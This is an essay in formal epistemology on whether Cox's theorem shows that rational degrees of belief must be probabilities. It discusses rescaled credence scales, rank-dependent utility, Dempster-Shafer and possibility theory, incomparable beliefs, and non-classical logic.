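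The philosopher Edward Elliott argues in the draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that this reply follows only if we assume numerical realism, the view that there is at most one correct way to assign numbers to a person's credences.

Numerical realism has the odd consequence that someone who is 37 per cent sure of rain has a different belief from someone whose probability for rain is 0.37, because percentages also violate the axioms by setting certainty at 100. But a bookmaker who switches from saying "two to one against" to saying "one chance in three" still thinks the horse is just as likely to win. The view is tempting when a person has an exact number in mind, and Elliott thinks students often presume it.

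### Weak realism

Zynda's own response was that what is real in a person's degrees of belief is at most what all adequate representations of them have in common. This is his weak realism. Paula's and Oscar's numbers share an order but not sums or ratios. Zynda wrote that on this approach degree of belief becomes "a purely ordinal notion", and readers have usually taken him to mean that nothing but order counts. (Elliott allows that he may have meant only that one can state the real facts without numbers.)

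If so, Oscar's beliefs are as probabilistic as Paula's. Stefánsson (2016) similarly holds that comparative beliefs are psychologically real and numerical ones are not, and that the fundamental norm of probabilism is a set of constraints on comparative beliefs. Neth also suggests that comparisons are real and that numerical probabilities are only "representational devices" for talking about them.

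Elliott objects that Zynda's test gives the wrong result for length. The metre scale and a scale on which the lengths of joined rods multiply do not have addition in common. Yet sums in metres correspond to something real, laying rods end to end, and products on the other scale correspond to the same thing.

Even the ranking of a person's beliefs by strength may fail the test. Zynda wanted to compare all the belief functions that yield the same preferences when combined in some way with some representation of value. One of these belongs to a person who thinks a coin is fair, and another to a person who gives heads a probability of only 1/4 but cares more about every outcome if the coin lands heads. The two people make the same choices but rank heads and tails differently, so if both functions count as adequate, the ranking is not real either.

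### Scalar and structural realism

Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, never changes which act has the highest expected utility, so decision theorists take the new numbers to describe the same desires. Scalar realism applies the same test to beliefs. With the utilities and the formula fixed, multiplying by a positive constant is the only rescaling of probabilities that never changes which act ranks highest. Converting probabilities to percentages therefore passes the test, but converting them to odds can change the ranking.

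Odds fail, for example, when one act gives a utility of 1 if the die shows three or more and another gives 1.5 if it shows an even number. Each gives 0 otherwise.

| Method | Three or more: 1 | Even: 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the usual formula | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Odds in the usual formula | 2 | 3/2 |
| Odds in a formula made for odds | 2/3 | 3/4 |

In the second row, Oscar's preference is the reverse of Paula's. A structural realist replies that Oscar changed the scale without changing the formula to match. With odds of o, the right weight for a utility is o/(1 + o), and with that weight Oscar prefers the second act, as Paula does. Structural realists hold that credences are real and help to cause preferences, but that the same credences can be represented in very different formats.

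Elliott reads Joyce's reply to Howson as suggesting that any linear transformation of a probability function represents the same credences. On that view, Maurice's numbers would qualify but Oscar's would not. Constructivists think probabilities only summarise preferences, so they treat any two descriptions that yield the same preferences as equivalent. The next table compares each description with ordinary probabilities.

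| View | Percentages | 9p + 1 | Odds | Other beliefs, offset by an attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical realism | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Scalar realism | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Affine realism (linear changes) | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Structural realism | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Constructivism | Same | Same | Same | Same |

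### Elliott's criterion

A structural realist needs a criterion that accepts odds without accepting everything that leads to the same choices. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a decision theory consists of a formula for valuing acts, the rule that people prefer acts with higher values, and limits on which belief functions and utility functions can be used in the formula. In expected utility theory, any probability function can be combined with any utility function, which reflects the realist's idea that beliefs and desires are separate causes of preference.

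Two theories of this kind have the same structure if one can translate the belief functions and utility functions of one into those of the other so that:

1. a single one-to-one function φ translates every belief value, and another one-to-one function translates every utility; and
2. for every permitted pair of a belief function and a utility function, the translated pair yields the same preferences in the second theory as the original pair does in the first.

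For Oscar, φ turns p into p/(1 − p), utilities stay the same, and the formula uses the weight o/(1 + o). Both conditions hold, so his numbers are a notational variant of Paula's. The second condition must hold for every permitted pair, so getting the same choices for one person is not enough to satisfy it.

The first condition resembles Cox's requirement of a single g but is more lenient, because φ need not be continuous or increasing. Someone who adds 1 to every probability above 1/2 has no rescaling in Cox's sense if their values are dense, but by Elliott's criterion their numbers are merely an unusual notation.

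### A separate attitude to risk

Rank-dependent utility theory adds a third ingredient, a risk function r, which rises from 0 to 1 as belief does. If an act has a good outcome b when E happens and a bad outcome w otherwise, its value is

u(w) + r(c(E)) × (u(b) − u(w)),

where c is the person's belief function. With more outcomes, the formula ranks them from best to worst and applies r to the person's belief that they will do at least as well as each one. If c is a probability function and r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility.

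Suppose one person believes to degree 0.6 that a football match will go ahead and to degree 0.4 that it will not, and has r(x) = x. Another believes the same propositions to degrees 0.7 and 0.3, and has r(0.7) = 0.6 and r(0.3) = 0.4. The two people value every bet on the match the same. Both belief functions are probability functions, and they rank the propositions in the same order. But the second person is more confident that the match will go ahead, and gives that confidence less weight when betting.

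The criterion distinguishes these two people. The natural way to find expected utility theory inside rank-dependent theory is to consider only people for whom r(x) = x, which excludes the second person. The second person's risk function could also change while their beliefs stayed the same, and they would then make different bets. Even without such a change, if each person could bet on either the match or a set of coin-toss results with a probability of 0.65, the first would prefer the coins and the second the match.

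Elliott considers another reading, on which the belief function and the risk function together make up what expected utility theory calls a credence. A belief of 0.7 with this risk function would then be one of many ways to have a credence of 0.6. But 0.7 would be only part of that credence, so the belief function alone would still not be a notational variant.

Someone who records squared probabilities and takes square roots before weighting utilities might be using a different notation, or might have less confidence and a risk function of r(x) = √x. The difference is whether the square root is part of the formula or an attitude that could vary while the beliefs stayed fixed. The arithmetic is the same either way, so the person's present choices cannot settle which it is.

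The person who gives heads 1/4 and cares more about what happens on heads fails the criterion for another reason. An outcome with a utility of 1 becomes worth 2 on heads and 2/3 on tails, and no single function of utility can give both values. This too is open to some dispute, because comparing theories with different ingredients requires a way to match up their parts. Elliott sets no formal limit on which matchings are allowed and relies on judgement to dismiss artificial ones.

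### "Twice as confident"

Paula is twice as confident in "one or two" as in "one", but Oscar's number for "one or two" is two and a half times his number for "one". If Paula and Oscar have the same beliefs, something other than the ratio of the numbers has to make it true that Paula is twice as confident.

In *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism*, Stefánsson (2017) treats such claims as a challenge for people who think that comparative belief is real and numerical degrees of belief are a useful fiction. He argues that at least some of these people can meet the challenge. The die is an easy case because "one or two" divides into two equally credible parts.

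Some orderings do not let us split the possibilities into equally likely parts. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* describes one with four possibilities. In a horse race with this ordering, horses B, C and D are equally likely to win, and horse A is exactly as likely to win as "B or C". But we can imagine copying each possibility and combining the copies like rods laid end to end. Certainty matches five copies of B, and A matches two, so five copies of A match two copies of certainty, and A has a probability of 2/5. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti generalised this reasoning in 1976. In a corrected form, their result is that comparisons determine a unique probability function exactly when there is only one consistent way to extend them to such copies. The comparisons then explain all the ratios, much as comparisons of rods explain ratios of length.

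With enough events, comparisons of probability always determine the numerical probabilities. Neth divides the possibilities into n equally probable parts and finds the largest number of parts that together are no more probable than rain. If that number is 3 out of 10, then 37 out of 100, then 371 out of 1,000, the fractions are approaching the probability of rain. The proof needs infinitely many possible states. Neth regards this requirement as a condition for measuring beliefs precisely, since it is not plausible as a demand of rationality.

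Comparisons among only a few events may not fix a person's exact degrees of belief. If someone thinks only about the football match, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 that it will go ahead give the same ordering. The ordering therefore does not determine whether they are at least twice as confident that the match will go ahead as that it will not. Elliott (2022), in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief*, doubts that purely ordinal comparisons can explain talk of ratios or distinguish enough states of belief, and this case supports both doubts.

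*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* defends the view that preferences can sometimes settle what the ordering of beliefs leaves open. The method goes back to Ramsey, who started with utilities. If a person is indifferent between a utility of 6 for certain and a bet that gives 10 if the match goes ahead and 0 if it does not, their probability for the match is 6/10. But the person with a belief of 0.7 and the risk function described above is also indifferent at 6, so Ramsey's method gives the right answer only for people who maximise expected utility.

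Even the meaning of "twice" depends on a convention, as Elliott (2024) points out in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*. On the scale where joining rods multiplies their values, a rod is "twice as long" as another if its value is the square of the other's. We could also combine lengths differently, such as by joining rods at right angles, and let the number for the hypotenuse be the sum of the numbers for the other two sides. Belief offers a similar choice. "Twice as confident" is normally based on "or", where the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives add. Someone could use "and" instead, and measure a belief by how many heads in a row from a fair coin would be equally hard to believe. A probability of 1/4 (two heads) would then be twice as far from certainty as 1/2 (one head).

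### What Cox's rules add

Elliott's criterion compares decision theories, and Cox's theorem does not involve decisions. But F and S can take the place of the formula that has to change with the scale. Oscar's rules for odds, xy/(1 + x + y) and 1/x, are translations of Paula's. By the same standard, any Bel that satisfies the premises of Cox's theorem is a notational variant of g(Bel), as long as F and S change too.

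These rules also give "twice as confident" a meaning on every scale. Let e be the value of a proposition that is exactly as credible as its negation, so that S(e) = e. Then A is half as credible as B if

Bel(A) = F(e, Bel(B)).

In words, A is as credible as the conjunction of B with something that has an even chance, supposing B.

| Scale | e | Value of "one or two" | F(e, that value) |
|---|---|---|---|
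| Probability | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Odds | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Squared probability | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/36 |

In every row, the last column is the value of "one". So Oscar can say that he is twice as confident in "one or two" as in "one", and mean what Paula means, without converting anything. F alone would not be enough, because squaring probabilities leaves F unchanged but turns a ratio of two into a ratio of four. Oscar also needs S to identify the even chance. If the values are dense, F and S determine g, so Oscar can recover every other ratio in the same way.

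F and S therefore give more information than a ranking of numbers, because they connect the ranking to "and" and "not". When values are dense, the person's comparisons between conditional beliefs already determine both rules, so F and S add nothing to those comparisons. They matter more when values are few, as for the person who thinks only about the football match. We can ask whether this person finds "the match goes ahead and a coin lands heads" more credible than "the match does not go ahead". They do only if they are more than twice as confident that the match will go ahead as that it won't. If their belief in the match is 0.6, the conjunction has the value 0.3, which is below 0.4. If it is 0.7, the conjunction has the value 0.35, which is above 0.3.

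This test does not involve desires, so it would work even for the Zen monk in an example Neth borrows from Lina Eriksson and Hájek. The monk has degrees of belief but does not care what happens, so no choice can reveal them. However, the test works only if the person is really disposed to combine beliefs by F. If F is only a curve that a theorist has drawn through a few points, it cannot show the person's ratios.

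### Adding and averaging the original numbers

Oscar's odds are equivalent to Paula's probabilities only if he adjusts everything he does with them. Suppose he adds his odds for "one" and "two" and concludes that "one or two" has odds of 2/5. A critic can object to this without claiming that probability is the correct scale. Given "one or two", "one" has even odds, a value of 1, so Oscar's own rule makes the odds of "one" F(1, 2/5), which is 1/6. This contradicts the odds of 1/5 he already gave it.

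Averaging can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Oscar finds two weather models equally credible, and his odds for rain are 1/9 if the first is correct and 1 if the second is. Averaging the odds gives 5/9, but his rules for "and" and "not" require odds of 3/7, which correspond to a probability of 0.3. The critic could not make this objection to an average of other people's opinions.

Choices are harder to criticise from Cox's premises alone. If Oscar puts odds into the usual formula, the act that gives 1 on three or more is worth 2 when he treats "three or more" as one event, and 4/5 when he adds up the four faces. The act that gives 1.5 on an even number is worth 3/2 when he treats "even" as one event, and 9/10 when he adds up the three faces. He prefers the first act under one description and the second under the other, although the description doesn't change what either act gives. That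 is a good reason to call him irrational, but it depends on a premise about choice.

Someone who records squared probabilities can avoid even this objection by using the rank-dependent formula with r(x) = x, because that formula gives the same value however one divides up the events. They would value a bet that gives 10 on heads and 0 on tails at 2.5. Their beliefs meet Cox's conditions, but they multiply utilities by the squares rather than their square roots. One could also describe them as having a credence of 1/2 in heads and being cautious about risk. The critic can reply that Cox has given them no reason to weight outcomes by g(Bel) instead of Bel, and that this needs a separate argument about rational choice.

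## Whether the theorem shows that probability is uniquely rational

Even if odds and probabilities describe the same beliefs, it does not follow that everyone ought to have beliefs of that kind. Some theories of uncertainty allow beliefs that no change of scale can turn into probabilities. Supporters of probability often cite Cox's theorem against these theories, but also for several other conclusions, which need different arguments.

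### Four claims made in Cox's name

The most modest claim is that some rescaling turns a rational person's beliefs into a probability:

1. A rational person's belief function meets Cox's premises, including density or a substitute for it.
2. Every belief function that meets those premises is isomorphic to a probability. (This is the theorem.)
3. Therefore, a rational person's belief function is isomorphic to a probability.

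The theorem supplies step 2 and nothing else. Step 1 is about what rationality requires, and a proof about functions cannot establish it.

The claim that rational beliefs are probabilities needs a further step:

1. A rational person's belief function is isomorphic to a probability.
2. A belief function and its rescalings describe the same credences.
3. Therefore, some probability function describes a rational person's credences.

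Here the theorem contributes only to step 1. Step 2 is the structural realist's view of scales. Anyone who rejects that view needs another premise to fix the scale, for example that belief values are fair prices.

A more ambitious claim is that no other theory of uncertainty is coherent:

1. A coherent theory of uncertainty allows only belief functions that meet Cox's premises.
2. Every belief function that meets those premises is isomorphic to a probability. (This is the theorem.)
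3. Rival theories allow belief functions that are not isomorphic to any probability.
4. Therefore, the rival theories are not coherent.

Simple arithmetic establishes step 3, as the examples below show, so the dispute is about step 1. Van Horn correctly says that the theorem shows that any system not isomorphic to probability theory must violate one of his requirements. Violating a requirement counts against a system only if the requirement is a good one, and he admits that he cannot make a compelling case for every requirement.

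The last claim is that a person's evidence fixes particular degrees of belief:

1. A rational person's belief function is isomorphic to a probability.
2. For any body of evidence, only one probability function is rational.
3. Therefore, the evidence fixes the probability of every proposition.

The theorem does not supply step 2. Suppose two doctors agree that a test is positive for 90 per cent of people with a disease and 10 per cent of people without it. Before the test, one gives a patient a probability of 0.1 of having the disease, and the other gives 0.5. On the supposition of a positive result, the first doctor's probability is 0.5 and the second's is 0.9. Both doctors obey the sum and product rules, so Cox's theorem cannot settle which of them is right. (When values are dense, only one rescaling gives a probability, but this concerns which probability represents beliefs that a person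 already has.)

Van Horn treats the choice of starting probabilities as a separate issue, for which Jaynes used additional principles. One was to look for changes to a problem that leave a person's information the same, and to require probabilities that those changes do not affect. Van Horn points out that this can leave several candidates if there are too few such changes, or none if there are too many. He also cites Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman's review of the available methods, which he thinks illustrates that Bayesians have too many ways to represent ignorance and no wide agreement on the right one. He doubts that this matters much in practice, since more and more scientists use Bayesian methods anyway.

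### Beliefs that no rescaling turns into probabilities

In the theory of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, a degree of belief in A can measure how strongly a person's evidence supports A, and evidence may support neither A nor its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who knows almost nothing about wine. She has no evidence that a Schilcher is red and none that it is white, but she is certain that it is one or the other because she has never heard of rosé. Her belief is 0 in "red", 0 in "white" and 1 in "red or white". For a coin she knows to be fair, her belief is 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, so the theory can distinguish ignorance from known chances.

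Formally, a person spreads a total weight of 1 over propositions, and their belief in A is the sum of the weights on propositions that guarantee A. Suppose a witness says that a getaway car was blue, and there is a 0.3 chance that the witness saw the car and a 0.7 chance that they made the story up. The person puts a weight of 0.3 on "blue" and the other 0.7 on "blue or not blue", because an invented story is no evidence about the colour. If the same person is about to draw a ticket from a bag of ten, three of which are red, they put 0.3 on "red" and 0.7 on "not red".

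| Proposition | Belief in it | Belief in its negation |
|---|---|---|
| The car was blue | 0.3 | 0 |
| The ticket will be red | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A negation function would have to turn 0.3 into both 0 and 0.7, so none exists. No rescaling g turns the values into probabilities either, because g(0.3) + g(0) and g(0.3) + g(0.7) would both have to be 1, and then g(0) would equal g(0.7).

Possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed, fails to be isomorphic to probability in a similar way. Each outcome has a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, and at least one outcome has degree 1. When there are finitely many outcomes, a proposition is as possible as the most possible outcome that makes it true. If someone gives a train's being on time a possibility of 1, its being late 0.7 and its being cancelled 0.4, then its being late or cancelled has a possibility of 0.7.

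| Proposition | Possibility | Possibility of its negation |
|---|---|---|
| The train runs (on time or late) | 1 | 0.4 |
| The train is not late (on time or cancelled) | 1 | 0.7 |

Two propositions can both have possibility 1 while their negations have possibilities 0.4 and 0.7, so no function can determine a negation's possibility from the proposition's. Rescaling possibilities into probabilities would also erase the difference between 0.4 and 0.7. Certainty has possibility 1, so the rescaling would have to turn 1 into a probability of 1, and both negations would then have probability 0.

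These examples show, without using Cox's theorem, that the rivals are not probability theory on another scale, so anyone who wants to reject the rivals has to defend the premise they violate.

Dempster-Shafer theory and ranking theory, both rivals to probability, conflict mainly with the premise about negation, not the one about conjunction. Dempster-Shafer theory gives each proposition a plausibility as well as a belief. The plausibility is 1 minus belief in the proposition's negation, and it is 1 for "blue" and 0.3 for "red". Under Dempster's rule for conditional values, plausibilities obey the product rule exactly. Ranking theory grades disbelief with whole numbers, with 0 for whatever a person does not disbelieve. The grade for "A and B" is the grade for B plus the grade for A supposing B, which is the product rule on another scale. But in both theories, the value of a proposition does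 not determine the value of its negation. In ranking theory, for example, someone could give grade 0 to both "the train runs" and "the train is not late", and give their negations grades 3 and 1.

A Dutch book argument does not settle the matter either. In Philippe Smets's transferable belief model, a version of Dempster-Shafer theory, people keep their non-additive beliefs but convert them into probabilities when they bet. The usual conversion divides unassigned weight equally among the possibilities it covers. For the car, if "blue" and "not blue" are the only possibilities considered, half of the 0.7 goes to "blue", so the fair price for a bet on "blue" is 0.65, while the fair price for a bet on the red ticket is 0.3. These prices obey the probability axioms, although the person believes both propositions to the same degree. A critic would need to add that equal beliefs require equal prices,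 which Smets denies.

### Whether all beliefs are comparable

Halpern's complaint that real-valued belief leaves no room for incomparable beliefs does not depend on any of these theories. Someone may have no opinion about whether rain in Lisbon next Tuesday is more credible than life on one of Jupiter's moons. Giving the two propositions the same number does not represent this. The proposition "there is life on one of the moons, or I draw ticket number 1 from a bag of 1,000" is slightly more credible than life on the moons alone, so it would then need a higher number than rain. But the person may still have no opinion about whether it is more credible than rain, and no assignment of real numbers can represent these attitudes.

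A set of probability functions can represent a state of belief that doesn't rank rain against life on the moons. Some functions in the set make rain more probable, and others make life on the moons more probable. Each function follows the rules of probability, but the set as a whole gives neither proposition a single value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such sets are more general than Dempster-Shafer theory, because every Dempster-Shafer belief function corresponds to a set of probabilities, but not every set of probabilities corresponds to a belief function.

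According to Van Horn, Jaynes defended comparability on pragmatic grounds. Van Horn adds that a single number is the simplest option, and that theories with two numbers lack the simple rule of maximising expected utility. These are good reasons for someone designing a robot, which has to choose between actions and so can't remain without an opinion, but weak reasons for calling a person irrational for not ranking a claim about Lisbon's weather against one about life on the moons. Halpern also reports that Jaynes conceded, in an appendix to his book, that partially ordered plausibilities, which leave some pairs unranked, may be a reasonable alternative to traditional probability theory.

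Van Horn's later theorem offers a better reply, because it derives comparability by counting cases instead of assuming it. When he announced the result in *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, he said it strengthened the case for "strong Bayesianism". But someone whose only evidence about the moons is a few half-remembered articles may be unable to state everything they know as a proposition in classical logic, and the theorem gives them no ranking until they can.

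### Whether one number is enough

Shafer replied to Van Horn's survey in 2004. According to Vukutu's *Limits of Bayesianism*, he objected that the theorem assumes a real-valued function should represent belief. Van Horn's survey quotes Shafer's explanation, from his 1976 book, that a person's degree of belief in A does not show how much they doubt A, so a full description also needs their degree of belief in not-A. For example, a person might believe "blue" and "red" equally, but have no reason to doubt "blue" and a strong reason to doubt "red".

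Averaging the necessity and possibility of each proposition into one number does not satisfy all of the theorem's premises. In possibility theory, the necessity of a proposition is 1 minus the possibility of its negation, so the averages for a proposition and its negation always add up to 1, and a negation function exists. But "on time" and "on time or cancelled" both have the value 0.65, although "cancelled" has the value 0.2, so no rescaling makes these values additive.

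Van Horn calls A and not-A "flip sides of the same question". He had defended this view more forcefully in a 1999 mailing list message, arguing that since exactly one of A and not-A is true, any evidence for A is evidence against not-A. Raising belief in A without lowering belief in not-A, he said, would allow that both might be true, which contradicts deductive logic. Smets responded by asking whether Van Horn had ever read about Dempster-Shafer theory, the transferable belief model or possibility theory.

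Van Horn's argument shows that evidence for A must count against not-A in some way, but it does not show that the number for A must determine the number for not-A. In the witness example, belief in "blue" and belief in "not blue" are both 0 before the witness speaks. Afterwards, belief in "blue" is 0.3 and belief in "not blue" is still 0, but the plausibility of "not blue" has fallen from 1 to 0.7. The report therefore does count against "not blue", and the person never allows that the car might be both blue and not blue.

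Shafer wants two numbers mainly so that they can represent ignorance. In his example, most people have no evidence about whether there is life around the star Sirius. If they divide the possibilities into life and no life and give each the same probability, the probability of life is 1/2, but if they divide them into life, planets without life, and no planets, it is 1/3. If they instead assign all their weight to the whole list of possibilities, and none to anything more specific, their belief in life is 0 under either division.

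Van Horn answers that people are never completely ignorant, and that the two divisions represent different information. Anyone who uses the list of three already knows that life requires planets, since the list leaves out life without planets. On this account, it is consistent to get 1/2 from one state of information and 1/3 from another.

This removes the contradiction, but the probability of life still depends on how the possibilities are listed. Someone who knows that life requires planets can divide planets without life into those with water and those without. Equal treatment would then give life a probability of 1/4, although the person has learned nothing new about Sirius. Cox's premises provide no reason to prefer one list to the others. A probabilist can avoid the problem by dropping the rule of equal treatment, but then has to choose a starting probability in some other way.

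Shafer's answer also has a drawback. A person with no evidence about Sirius gives "there is life" and "there are planets" the same belief, 0, and the same plausibility, 1. Yet life guarantees planets, and there could be planets without life, so it seems the person should be more confident that there are planets. Belief and plausibility don't reflect this difference here, but probability can, by giving a positive value to planets without life. This seems a better argument against Dempster-Shafer theory than the appeal to deductive logic, though it relies on the premise that a proposition with extra ways of being true must always have a higher value.

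Probability is not the only theory that a set of axioms can single out. Van Horn reports that Smets gave requirements that lead necessarily to Dempster-Shafer belief functions, and that Snow showed how weakening Cox's premises allows some possibility distributions. The choice between the theories therefore depends on which axioms are reasonable, and Van Horn identifies the use of a single number as probably the most important point of disagreement.

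### Whether every proposition is true or false

Cox's theorem also assumes classical logic, including the law of excluded middle, under which "A or not-A" is always true. *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (Colyvan, 2004) examines the theorem's logical assumptions and concludes that it does not support the claim that the probability calculus is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

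The proof uses classical logic in at least two places. The equation S(S(x)) = x treats "not-not-A" as the same proposition as A. The proof of additivity splits "A or B" into the case where A is true and the case where A is false.

Intuitionistic logic, which ties the truth of a mathematical statement to having a proof of it, accepts neither step in general. Suppose a mathematician has shown that a contradiction would follow if no number had a certain property, but has no method for finding a number that has it. Let A be the claim that such a number exists. For an intuitionist, "not-not-A" is then certain but A is not, so S(S(x)) would be greater than x and the theorem does not apply. Vukutu points out that Kolmogorov, who gave probability its standard axioms, also helped to formalise intuitionistic logic.

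Vagueness provides more ordinary examples. According to *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, it is indeterminate whether the word "rich" applies to certain moderately rich people. Someone who knows exactly how much such a person owns may still have little confidence that the person is rich and little confidence that the person is not. If this attitude is reasonable, degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation need not add up to 1, and there need not be any rescaling that makes them do so.

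Colyvan (2008), in *Is Probability the Only Coherent Approach to Uncertainty?*, argues that the case for probability as the only sensible approach depends on controversial assumptions about the nature of uncertainty. One response is that people should speak more precisely. Fourcultures' *Being Vague about Risk Assessment* describes Colyvan's reply to Granger Morgan and Max Henrion, who wrote in a textbook on uncertainty that such imprecision is "usually relatively easy to remove with a bit of clear thinking". Colyvan pointed out that their claim itself uses at least four vague terms, which one would not expect if imprecision were so easy to remove.

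Van Horn defends the theorem by distinguishing degrees of plausibility from degrees of truth. Someone who has seen Jim sitting at a table may be unsure whether Jim is over six feet tall. The theorem concerns this kind of uncertainty, about a claim that is either true or false. By contrast, "Jim is tall" may be only somewhat true if he is five feet eleven. Van Horn suggests either treating such a statement as true or false, as an approximation, or replacing it with a precise one, such as "Mary said that Jim is tall".

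This is a reasonable way to limit what the theorem covers, but it means giving up the claim that probability is the only coherent approach to every kind of uncertainty. The replacement also changes the question, since a patient who wonders whether a drug's side effects are serious wants to know more than whether a doctor called them serious. However, Colyvan's objection does not affect the theorem for questions with precise answers. Caticha gives a different derivation, partly in response to critics of Cox's axioms, but it also starts from the Boolean "and" and "or" of classical logic.

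Colyvan's objection also doesn't explain what is wrong with using one number for the getaway car, which was either blue or not. Another participant in the 1999 exchange pointed out to Van Horn that supporters of Dempster-Shafer theory accept excluded middle for the problems to which they apply it, while supporters of fuzzy sets deny that A and not-A exclude each other. So even complete agreement about logic would not answer Shafer's objection.

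### How writers cite the theorem

Cheeseman called the theorem the "strongest argument" for using standard probability theory. He could be right even if other theories are coherent, because a method can have the best arguments in its favour without being compulsory. Halpern also mentions a 1986 paper by Eric Horvitz, David Heckerman and Curtis Langlotz that used the theorem to compare probability with other approaches to uncertainty. The theorem suits this purpose well because it lets a reader identify which premise each alternative violates.

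At the other extreme, John Norton charges in *Not Bayes* that attempts to vindicate probability, including Cox's and Jaynes's, already have the probability calculus built into their assumptions. This alone is not a fault, since the premises of any valid proof are jointly strong enough for its conclusion. The charge is fair against someone who uses the theorem to refute Shafer, because the premises already rule out his theory. It is less fair when the audience already accepts a single number and a negation function, because they may not have expected these premises, with a few others, to lead to the sum and product rules.

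LessWrong's entry on Cox's theorem has become more cautious. An early version said that the theorem and the Dutch book argument allow "confidence in" probability theory as a system of normative reasoning. Editors later changed "confidence in" to "an argument for". The entry says that systems meeting certain criteria must be "structurally equivalent" to probability theory, which is a fair description of isomorphism.

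*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* is less consistent. Its introduction describes Bayesian probability as mathematically proven to be the unique, consistent approach to inference under uncertainty. The later qualification about a constant exponent concerns only the choice of scale. A footnote to that qualification lists Cox's assumptions: real-valued belief, agreement with classical logic when nothing is uncertain, and the same answer from equivalent lines of reasoning. These assumptions matter much more to the introduction's claim than the exponent does, because Shafer and others reject how Cox represents belief.

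Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, applies the theorem to courts. According to relative plausibility theory, judges and juries compare the explanations offered by the two sides and decide whether one is sufficiently more plausible. Lazic argues that this theory is compatible with probability because it describes the task, while probability describes a way of carrying it out. He requires plausibilities to respect logic, to respond sensibly to evidence, to take all the relevant evidence into account, to be the same for equivalent states of knowledge, and not to depend on the order of reasoning. He then cites Cox's result that any such plausibilities can be mapped to probabilities, and concludes that probability is "a uniquely coherent framework".

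However, Lazic's list of requirements does not include the requirement that the plausibility of A determine that of not-A. Dempster-Shafer theory is consistent with classical logic, and its rule for combining independent evidence gives the same result in any order. His conclusion therefore depends on Cox's premise about negation, which Lazic does not state or defend.

Lazic also moves too quickly from saying that plausibilities can be mapped to probabilities to saying that they are probabilities. He grants that his requirements do not determine a unique numerical scale, but he defines relative plausibility as the ratio of two plausibilities and then replaces both with probabilities. Suppose the prosecution's explanation has a probability of 0.6 and the defence's has 0.3. The ratio is 2 in probabilities, 3.5 in odds and 4 in squared probabilities. If the standard of proof required the prosecution's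 explanation to be at least three times as plausible as the defence's, the prosecution would lose on the first scale and win on the other two. Lazic could avoid this by defining the ratio on the probability scale from the start, but Cox's theorem would not justify using that scale for the court's standard.
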